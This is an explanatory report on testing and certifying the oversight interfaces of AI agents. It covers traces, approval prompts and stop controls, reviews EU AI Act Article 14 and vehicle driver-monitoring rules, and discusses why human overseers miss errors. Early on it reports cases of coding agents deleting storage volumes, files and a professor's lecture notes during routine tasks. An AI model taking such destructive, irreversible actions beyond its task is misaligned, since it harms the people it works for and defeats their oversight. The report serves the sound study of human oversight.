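# Certifying the Human Oversight Interface of AI Agents

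## What is an oversight interface, and what would it mean to certify one?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or using websites, with little step-by-step instruction. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads about them. Vendors and lawmakers therefore expect a person, the overseer, to notice an error and step in. The oversight interface is everything the overseer uses to see what the agent is doing and to change or stop it: prompts, logs, plans, alerts, dashboards and stop controls.

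Most testing of AI products concerns the model, the trained system that selects the agent's actions. A newer question is whether a regulator could also test the interface and reject a product whose interface fails. The evidence so far comes from car regulators' existing approval tests for systems that watch drivers, the article on human oversight in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and experiments on what people catch when they supervise agents.

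For example, an employee at a company that pays for more cloud storage than it needs might ask an agent to find and delete outdated files. Most of what the agent selects is rubbish, but it is also about to delete a folder that holds the only copies of signed customer contracts. The folder's name ends in "old", and nobody has opened it for fourteen months.

Real cases are similar. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, a coding agent doing a routine task at the startup PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. In the case covered by Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the AI also deleted a year of lecture notes.

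### The parts of the interface

The employee has several chances to save the contracts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Developers set limits before the work started; one kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent. In the storage case, that plan might name the folder.

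While the agent is running, the overseer can read the action trace, which is the record of its steps with any explanations or screenshots. The agent may show an approval prompt, a request that the overseer allow or refuse one action before it happens. The interface may also include alerts or a dashboard, and it should include a stop control, which is a button, command or procedure that halts the agent. Afterwards the overseer reviews the result, though this may be too late if the agent has deleted contracts.

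The developers in these interviews rarely watched an agent live and relied on review at the end. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the habit may partly reflect that company. Still, displaying a trace does not ensure that anyone reads it.

### Testing the model and testing the interface

A model evaluation measures how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose an evaluator runs the agent on a thousand storage jobs with nobody watching and counts 20 wrong deletions. An interface evaluation measures how many of those errors a person at the screen stops in time. The company suffers 12 losses if overseers stop 8 of them, but only 5 if they stop 15.

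Better models reduce the 20, but no pre-release test can reliably bring it to zero. Agents take on open-ended tasks, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures in advance, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues.

Two products with the same model can score differently on the interface evaluation. Suppose one asks the employee "Run cleanup script?" with yes and no buttons. The other names the folder, counts the files, gives the date when someone last opened them and warns that deletion is permanent. The model makes the same mistake in both, but the employee is more likely to catch it in the second and keep the contracts from being deleted.

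Products on the market do vary in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only 10 offered detailed action traces with the model's reasoning visible, 5 had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live, and 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented stop even though they ran autonomously. One of those four, HubSpot's Breeze, uses only OpenAI models, as does OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which has a watch mode and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. The Index recorded features without testing them, so it shows that interfaces differ but not which ones work.

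### From display to effective stop

For the employee to save the contracts, the interface first has to show the problem. The employee then has to notice it, understand what it means, and act before the deletion is complete. Finally, the stop has to take effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for AI systems in general: the right information is available, the overseer detects it, interprets it correctly and can act on it, and a workable intervention exists.

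Since each step depends on the ones before it, the probability of a successful intervention is a product of conditional probabilities (the bar reads "given that"):

P(success) = P(shown) × P(noticed and understood | shown) × P(in time | noticed and understood) × P(stop takes effect | in time)

In an invented example, the interface shows 95% of wrong deletions, overseers notice and understand half of those, they act in time on 80% of what they notice, and the stop control works 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 wrong deletions, the interface shows 950, and overseers notice and understand 475, respond in time to 380, and effectively stop about 376. The share stopped is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.38.

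So the overseer fails in more than six cases out of ten, even though three of the four figures look good. A perfect stop control would raise the overseer's success rate by less than half a percentage point, while raising the second figure from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring it to about 0.60.

Because the probability in the formula is conditional, it has to be the stop button's success rate when people press it in real use. Engineers who press the button a thousand times at the start of a job may well find that it works 990 times, but in real use people press it late, when the command may already have gone to the storage provider.

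A person overseeing an agent may have only seconds to intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an agent that allegedly removed more than 450 files a second. Nobody can read a trace at that speed. An approval prompt gives people time by making the agent wait, and an undo period does so by letting them reverse the action afterwards. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on the dashboard, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions were immediate and had no undo period. Railway recovered the data, and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the company has since extended the 48 hours to both routes.

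The last step can also fail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, observes that a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. For instance, closing the agent's window does not stop a deletion job already running on the provider's servers.

Perez also describes a case in which the stop control worked but nobody used it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. An inspector who checked only that the button was present, visible and working would have passed that escalator.

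### Detection rate and false-stop rate

The detection rate is the share of faulty or dangerous actions that overseers catch. In the worked example it is 47.5%, the product of the first two figures. Overseers catch some of these actions too late, and some attempts to stop them fail, so the share stopped in time is 38%. The two rates should be close at an approval prompt, where the agent waits for an answer.

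An overseer who refuses everything catches every dangerous action but also prevents the agent from doing any useful work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, notes that scoring only the hits "rewards suspicion". A test therefore also needs the false-stop rate, the share of harmless actions that overseers wrongly refuse or halt. Neither rate is enough alone, since an overseer who approves everything has a false-stop rate of zero. False stops can also do harm. Perez notes that a needless press of the escalator's stop button can injure riders, and an agent halted midway through a reorganisation may leave files duplicated or missing.

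Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates two things that these rates mix together. Sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them, in the plain wording of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers were language models and not people. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-stop rate)

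where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose overseers using one product catch 80% of dangerous actions and refuse 40% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. With a second product they catch 70% and refuse 10%, for a d′ of about 1.8. The second interface makes danger easier to tell from routine, even though its detection rate is lower. A banner warning that agents make mistakes might push people from the second pattern towards the first by making them warier of everything.

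The difference matters more when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, overseers using the first product catch 8 of them and block 396 harmless actions, while overseers using the second catch 7 and block 99. Few companies would tolerate the first product for long, and an employee who had to use it would soon start approving actions without checking them.

### Why people miss what is on the screen

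The worked example's weak figure was for noticing and understanding, a weakness psychologists were studying long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without enough checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that this bias leads to errors of omission and commission. An employee who overlooks the contracts because no alert appeared makes an error of omission, while one who approves the deletion because the agent labelled the folder obsolete makes an error of commission.

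The review found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. A line in the manual telling users to check carefully is therefore a poor safeguard. Complacency, a related problem, arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention. This is normal for someone who hands a chore to an agent to get on with something else, so a test in which overseers have nothing else to do would make the product look better than it is. These experiments used older decision aids, so the size of the effect with current agents needs to be measured separately.

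Attention also fades when little happens. Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that alarms must detect rare faults, then asked who would notice when the alarm itself failed. Plants had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts have a similar defect, because users who answer too many of them stop looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue".

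Bainbridge's half-hour figure is for quiet displays and does not apply to an agent's trace, where steps often arrive faster than anyone can review them. But her point that people monitor a system badly once it has worked acceptably for a long time still applies, so the two evaluations are not independent. If a new model makes 2 wrong deletions per thousand jobs instead of 20, the overseer sees an error a tenth as often and may catch a smaller share. In that case, a buyer who assumes that the old 38% still holds will overestimate the protection.

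She also raised a harder objection: if an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person told to check those decisions has "an impossible task". This applies less in the storage case, where the employee knows what a signed contract is worth and needs only to see that one is in the folder. It applies much more when the agent has written thousands of lines in a programming language the overseer hardly knows, and redesigning the screen will not give the overseer that knowledge.

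### What certification involves

Certifying something means confirming, by an agreed procedure, that it meets a stated requirement. A working scheme needs five elements. The entries for the storage agent below are examples with invented figures.

| Element | For the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Requirement | An overseer can stop a wrong deletion before the company loses the files |
| Test method | Office staff supervise the agent during other work, while the examiner slips in wrong deletions |
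| Threshold | Overseers stop at least 80% of the wrong deletions and refuse at most 5% of harmless actions |
| Examiner | The vendor, a laboratory or a public authority |
| Consequence of failing | The vendor may not sell the product, or must switch off permanent deletion |

The test method is the difficult part. A checklist of features would be easy to apply, but the escalator in *The Law of Stop* would pass it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, asks evaluators to measure detection, the quality and timing of interventions, mental load and recovery, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

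Users' confidence is also a poor measure of how well they supervise. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents and found that their confidence stayed flat from task to task while their detection of defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Carefulness in reviewing code doesn't reliably predict how closely people review an agent's actions, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

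The remaining option is to observe the overseer directly, using seeded faults, which are errors or dangerous actions that the examiner plants to see whether the overseer catches them. Because the examiner knows which actions are bad, they can count both the bad actions the overseer catches and the acceptable ones the overseer stops by mistake.

Certificates are already familiar in this market. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products cited a compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how an organisation manages security and data. They found third-party testing of any kind for only three. A company can be certified for security and data management even if nobody has checked whether its customers notice when an agent deletes the wrong thing.

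The threshold for certification is partly a political choice. An experiment can show that overseers stop 70% of wrong deletions, but whether 70% is enough depends on what the lost files are worth, whether anyone can recover them, and how many interruptions to harmless jobs people will tolerate.

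## What does the EU AI Act require of an oversight interface, and who checks it?

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require some AI systems to have an adequate oversight interface before they can be sold. Article 14 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) obliges providers to design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The Article sets no detection rate or other numerical threshold for effective oversight, and in most cases the provider itself decides whether its product complies.

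### Which agents fall under Article 14

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Otherwise its use must appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring, recruitment and asylum. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

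Neither route depends on how much an agent can do unsupervised. Article 14 does not cover the storage agent, even though the agent can destroy the only copies of a company's contracts, because clearing out files is not a listed use. The article does cover an agent that ranks job applicants, sends rejections and books interviews, even if it runs on the same model.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because their classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, as described in its instructions and sales material. If an employer buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It is then responsible for effective oversight through an interface that another company designed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which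 amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original provider to hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its product is not to become a high-risk system.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can also exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk rules by concluding, on one of the listed grounds, that it poses no significant risk. One ground covers systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a system meant only to support them. The provider must document its conclusion and register the system, but no authority reviews the conclusion before sale.

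The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on sale by then have a grace period. A recruitment agent that is first sold in November 2027 may stay on the market without meeting Article 14 until its provider significantly changes the design.

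### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires interface tools that permit effective oversight. Under paragraph 2, the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse to include uses outside the intended purpose that result from foreseeable human behaviour. This arguably includes clearing a queue of approval prompts without reading them. If so, a provider could not defend its interface by assuming that overseers read attentively.

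Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the recruitment agent, a pause before each rejection email would be a built-in measure, while limiting how many applications one recruiter reviews per hour would be the deployer's job. A test of the interface covers only what the provider has built in. The choice also gives the provider some room to build few measures into the interface and describe the rest in the manual.

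Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below gives an assessment of how far each one could be observed in a test.

| Ability | Can a test observe it? |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Yes. Overseers can predict where the agent will fail, and the examiner can count the seeded faults they detect |
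| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Only indirectly. Awareness is a state of mind, but the examiner can count how often overseers accept wrong outputs |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Yes, where the examiner knows the correct interpretation |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Partly by inspection, which shows whether the controls work. Whether people use them takes a trial |
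| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Yes. Engineers can test the halt, and a trial shows whether people trigger it in time |

A provider could also document all five without observing anyone, by pointing to a page in the manual or a training course. For understanding and interpretation, users' own reports may also mislead. In *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues distinguish satisfaction with a system's explanations from the ability to perceive, understand and predict how it processes information, and argue that people's capacity to oversee a system depends on that ability. An examiner could therefore show recruiters a set of applications and ask which ones the agent is likely to rank wrongly, rather than ask whether its explanations were clear.

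Because the stop requirement calls for a "safe state", an examiner would need to check what remains after the halt as well as whether the agent stopped. If a recruiter halts the agent after it has sent 200 of 500 rejections, for example, the employer may want to withdraw some of those already sent. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so the overseer can usefully intervene only before the agent takes them.

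Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only number in Article 14. Logs can show whether two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second check added much. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if the same resemblance misleads them both, the figure could stay close to 20%. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

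Beyond the interface itself, Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities, its limitations and the oversight measures. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers can have little evidence that they have done this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so Article 26 does not apply to someone overseeing a personal agent at home.

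### What the automation bias clause can demand

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of the five abilities to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. A recruitment agent could then comply by displaying a banner that warns recruiters against trusting AI too much. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider has to take measures that make the bias less likely and check whether they worked. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, instructions and training did not prevent the bias, which supports this reading.

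The provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles, how much training they get and what conditions they work in. Automation bias appears in the Act only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that Article 26 also obliges deployers to address it, as far as they control the causes, but this is not explicit in the text.

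Proving a breach would also be difficult. A single wrong approval may be an ordinary mistake, so showing bias usually takes many decisions. Re-creating the situation in an experiment afterwards is likely to be too slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the logged decision times. If a recruiter confirmed 300 rejections at two seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude that nobody read the applications.

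People sometimes disagree about which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats a selection rate below 80% of the best-performing group's rate as a sign of unfairness. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. The deployer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's formula. An examiner could avoid the dispute by planting only undeniable errors, such as crediting one applicant with another's degree, but overseers who catch those may still miss unfair patterns.

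Article 14's clause on over-reliance is also one-sided, because it omits the opposite error of rejecting sound output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may have an incentive to design systems that push overseers towards overcorrecting. In a trial, such a design would raise both the detection rate and the false-stop rate. The false stops would harm deployers, as well as applicants whose correct results an overseer had overturned.

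### Who checks compliance

A conformity assessment is the procedure for demonstrating that a product meets EU law. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself. VDE, a German technical association, explains that this route, called internal control, involves no notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. The maker of the recruitment agent could therefore put it on sale without anyone outside the company having seen the interface.

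The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, and that assessment also covers Article 14. A notified body that already examines a medical device would also examine how a doctor oversees the AI inside it. Some sector laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Under the amendment, they may do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight.

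After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities take over its supervision, except in some cases where the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. In those cases, the European Union's amendment generally gives sole supervision to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. For example, the AI Office would supervise a recruitment agent that OpenAI sold in Europe, but a national authority would supervise one that a small firm built on OpenAI's model.

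The AI Office can order access to a system, demand explanations, appoint independent experts and impose fines. It could use these powers to commission a trial of a suspect interface, though no rule requires it to. The Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale. Those tests could include a trial with overseers, but Article 14 does not require one.

### Standards and official guidance

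The standard on oversight may largely settle what "effectively" means in practice, because harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity and can let a provider avoid a notified body. The standard is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body, shows that the draft appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The European committee had earlier planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight together in Part 1 of the series, which now covers only logging.

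BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing, describes the draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market. This scope statement mentions no performance threshold or test with users, though the body of the draft, which contains the requirements, may include them. But it would be hard to set one detection rate for both recruitment software and insulin pumps in a standard that covers every sector.

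The timetable may make a weak first version of the oversight standard hard to correct. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided as an exceptional measure that delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then be addressed only in the next version. If this shortcut applies to the oversight standard, the standard might be published without a requirement for user testing, even if a critic asked for one during the enquiry.

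An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation, and its draft went out for comment in November 2025. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) offers guidance on human control and monitoring for all types of organisation. Guidance can recommend a test, but it sets no requirement that a product could fail. Following an international document also does not by itself give a product the EU's presumption of conformity.

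The Commission's web page on Article 14 briefly restates the duties and sets no threshold. The amendment requires the Commission to publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027. Neither document is about testing overseers.

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately generates some wrong outputs to test whether overseers catch them. In the guide's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must spot the problem, mark it as an error and enter the correct dose. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. It runs only in test environments, because a false dose in normal use could reach a patient.

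This is a test with seeded faults, and AESIA offers it as a way to meet the automation bias clause. But the guide sets no number of errors, detection rate or false-stop rate that would count as passing. The only documents it requires for this measure are manuals describing the forced error function, not the test results, so a provider could have complete paperwork even if every doctor failed the test.

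For high-risk uses, AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. When an agent takes hundreds of steps, validating each one is likely to cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The advice better suits the guide's examples, such as a doctor who approves one dose at a time and has only a single decision to consider.

### Checklists and empirical tests

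Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to develop somewhere between two extremes. One extreme is a checklist that turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, whether the overseer has had adequate training to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and whether a stop button exists. A product could satisfy every item even if its overseers never caught an error.

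Checklists are cheap and give small companies a clear idea of what to do, but it is hard to know where to stop adding items. An auditor could also ask about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, each at any level of detail. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

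At the other end is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override wrong decisions accurately. A study could also compare several designs to see which works best. This produces direct evidence of effectiveness, but Langer and colleagues point out that planning and interpreting the studies requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that reliable conclusions often need more than one study. Results may not carry over from one setting to another, and it is unclear whether a company must repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

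Laux and Ruschemeier take a similar view of the cost. They suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require it for all high-risk systems. They propose instead a standard that refers to the current state of research and includes a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. This checklist would be better than copying Article 14 directly, because each item would have evidence behind it. But a remedy that worked in past experiments may not work in a new agent's interface.

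Langer and colleagues also consider combining the checklist with empirical testing, using a test only where the checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but the most worrying products may be ones that clearly pass the checklist. An interface with a stop button, a training course and a warning banner would pass every item and never be tested. It would be safer to choose which products to test by how much harm a missed error could do. A recruitment agent that sends rejections by itself would then need a test even with a perfect checklist, while a tool that only sorts applications into folders might not.

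### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot perform the oversight such policies assign to them, and that the policies then legitimise systems that should have faced closer scrutiny. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by saying that an official reviews every decision, even if the official almost never notices a mistake.

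A certificate could make this worse. If an authority approves an interface because it has the right features, the deployer can cite that approval, and the overseer may be blamed for missing an error that few people would have caught. Self-assessment carries the same risk, since the provider has a commercial reason to conclude that oversight works.

Green proposes that before institutions adopt a system, they should have to show that the planned oversight works. His proposal concerns government, where people often cannot choose another provider, and Langer and colleagues also note that the public sector may need stricter rules than private companies. Requiring this of every commercial agent would be expensive, but the same reasoning applies to a private employer whose agent rejects applicants who never agreed to its use.

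The proposal also changes what a failed test means. A provider that fails on features can add the missing button and apply again. If overseers fail because they face what Bainbridge called an "impossible task", human oversight should not count as a reason to let the agent take the actions they oversee.

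## How do vehicle regulators test whether a driver is watching?

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for effective oversight without setting numerical limits. Car regulators also rely on a person to supervise a machine that usually works, but they have set limits in seconds and percentages. A car that does not meet these limits does not get type approval, a public authority's confirmation before sale that a vehicle design meets a regulation's requirements.

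Most of these limits concern driver monitoring, meaning sensors and software that assess from gaze, head position or hands whether a driver is paying attention. A typical test evaluates the car rather than the driver, who looks away or closes their eyes on purpose while the examiner checks whether the car responds in time.

### Regulation 171 and the supervising driver

The closest parallel to an agent and its overseer is a car that steers and brakes by itself while the driver supervises. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree common vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers the "driver control assistance systems" in these cars. A system may hold the lane, keep its distance and help with lane changes, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road the whole time.

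The regulation's introduction says drivers need monitoring because the better the system, the more likely they are to trust it and the less closely they supervise it over time. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators in 1983. The regulation therefore requires that the system switch on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor them. The system may not begin a lane change while it is warning the driver to pay attention, even if the driver has confirmed the manoeuvre. An approval prompt built on this principle would reject a click from an overseer who did not seem to be looking.

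The wording of each requirement in the regulation also reflects how far an examiner can test it. The system "shall" do something if examiners expect to see it in every relevant test, and "shall aim to" do it if circumstances may get in the way. If performance is hard to measure directly, the system "shall be designed to" do it, and the examiner studies the design instead. The regulation uses "shall be designed to" for its main goal, keeping the driver engaged, and "shall" for the warning deadlines. A manufacturer can therefore fail a test because a warning came late, but examiners audit the manufacturer's documents to assess whether drivers stay engaged.

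That audit is one of three sources of evidence. The authority, or a laboratory acting on its behalf (a technical service), also tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the system after sale.

### Hands off and eyes off

Regulation 171 defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Those are mostly mental abilities, which no sensor in the car can measure. The detailed rules use two physical conditions instead.

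A driver is "motorically disengaged" when their hands are off the steering wheel, and "visually disengaged" when their gaze or head points away from every area that matters for the current driving task. The system must at least track the driver's eyes, and may use head position when it cannot read the eyes or when head position allows a quicker assessment. The manufacturer specifies which areas matter and when, so a side mirror could count during a lane change, but the dashboard and instrument panel never count. These criteria do not detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

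The rule for looking back is looser. The driver counts as engaged again after looking at a relevant area for a "sufficient duration", which must be at least 200 milliseconds. If a manufacturer applied only that minimum, a driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds without ever reaching the five-second limit for a warning. Their eyes would be on the road 4% of the time. The regulation does require manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as demanding a longer look back, but it doesn't set any numerical requirements for it.

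### Eighteen seconds

The deadlines run from the moment the driver looks away. The table shows what happens when a driver keeps their hands on the wheel, never looks back at the road and ignores every warning. The distances are for a car travelling at a steady 100 km/h.

| Latest time | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration | 139 m |
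| 8 seconds | Intensify the request, always with a sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed, immediately | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 500 m |

The regulation states most of these as intervals. The stronger request comes at most 3 seconds after the first one, and the demand to take control at most 5 seconds after that. The safe stop must begin within 10 seconds of the first intensified warning, which gives a limit of 18 seconds (8 + 10). The warnings apply above 10 km/h. A manufacturer may act sooner or skip stages.

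The time limits are longer for hands off the wheel than for eyes off the road. The first request comes after 5 seconds without a hand on the wheel, or after 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is still looking where they should. The car must intensify the request within another 10 seconds and begin the safe stop within 10 more. A driver who watches the road with folded arms could travel for up to 30 seconds before the car starts to stop.

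If a driver's inattention makes the car begin more than one of these safe stops in a single drive, the manufacturer must have a way to keep the driver from switching the system on again until the next drive.

These deadlines limit how long inattention can last, but they do not ensure that the driver will see any particular hazard. At 100 km/h, a car can travel 139 metres before it has to react to the driver's inattention, which is partly why the regulation also requires automatic emergency braking. Separate tests of the controls cover whether a driver who does look up can take over safely.

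### The 2026 amendments

The times in the table come from the original regulation, in force since September 2024. Governments have since extended it through what UNECE calls series of amendments, each adding new kinds of driving. They adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

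Under the new series, cars may now start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. On motorways they may do so while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but on other roads the hands must stay on.

It is less certain that the 5-, 8-, 13- and 18-second times also apply to cars approved under the new series. The late corrections listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) contain no new warning times, but they are only a small part of the amendment. During the negotiations, Norway's delegate welcomed "enhancements" to the driver monitoring provisions, which suggests that at least some of those provisions changed. A draft supplement to the original version, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would also reword the paragraphs on how a system decides that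 a driver has looked away.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, another draft supplement, to the earlier 01 series, would let cars omit the request to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. It was due for a vote in November 2026. When drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the hands-off timer no longer applies, and the car has to judge mainly from their eyes whether they are watching.

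GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes minutes of a January meeting at which China's delegate asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier series before amending it. Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses rather than correcting safety defects in the previous one. He cited no evaluation, and the chair of the parent working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway also worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car bring these systems too close to automated driving, where the driver need not supervise. Regulators were therefore relying on a precise test for inattention in more and more situations before they had shown how well it worked on the road.

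### A trial with sleepy drivers

Regulation 171 applies only to cars with this kind of assistance. EU law also requires ordinary cars to monitor drivers for drowsiness, which plays a part in 10–25% of EU road crashes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out the detailed rules, which include a trial with human participants and a pass mark. The AI Act includes no such trial.

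The system usually infers drowsiness from the driving, without a view of the driver's face. Signs include fewer but larger steering corrections and more wandering within the lane. The system must switch on above 70 km/h. Because no machine can imitate a tired driver well enough, the Commission concluded that a fixed set of tests could not fully examine such systems. Manufacturers therefore have to run a trial with people, on the road or in a simulator, or use existing data from human drivers.

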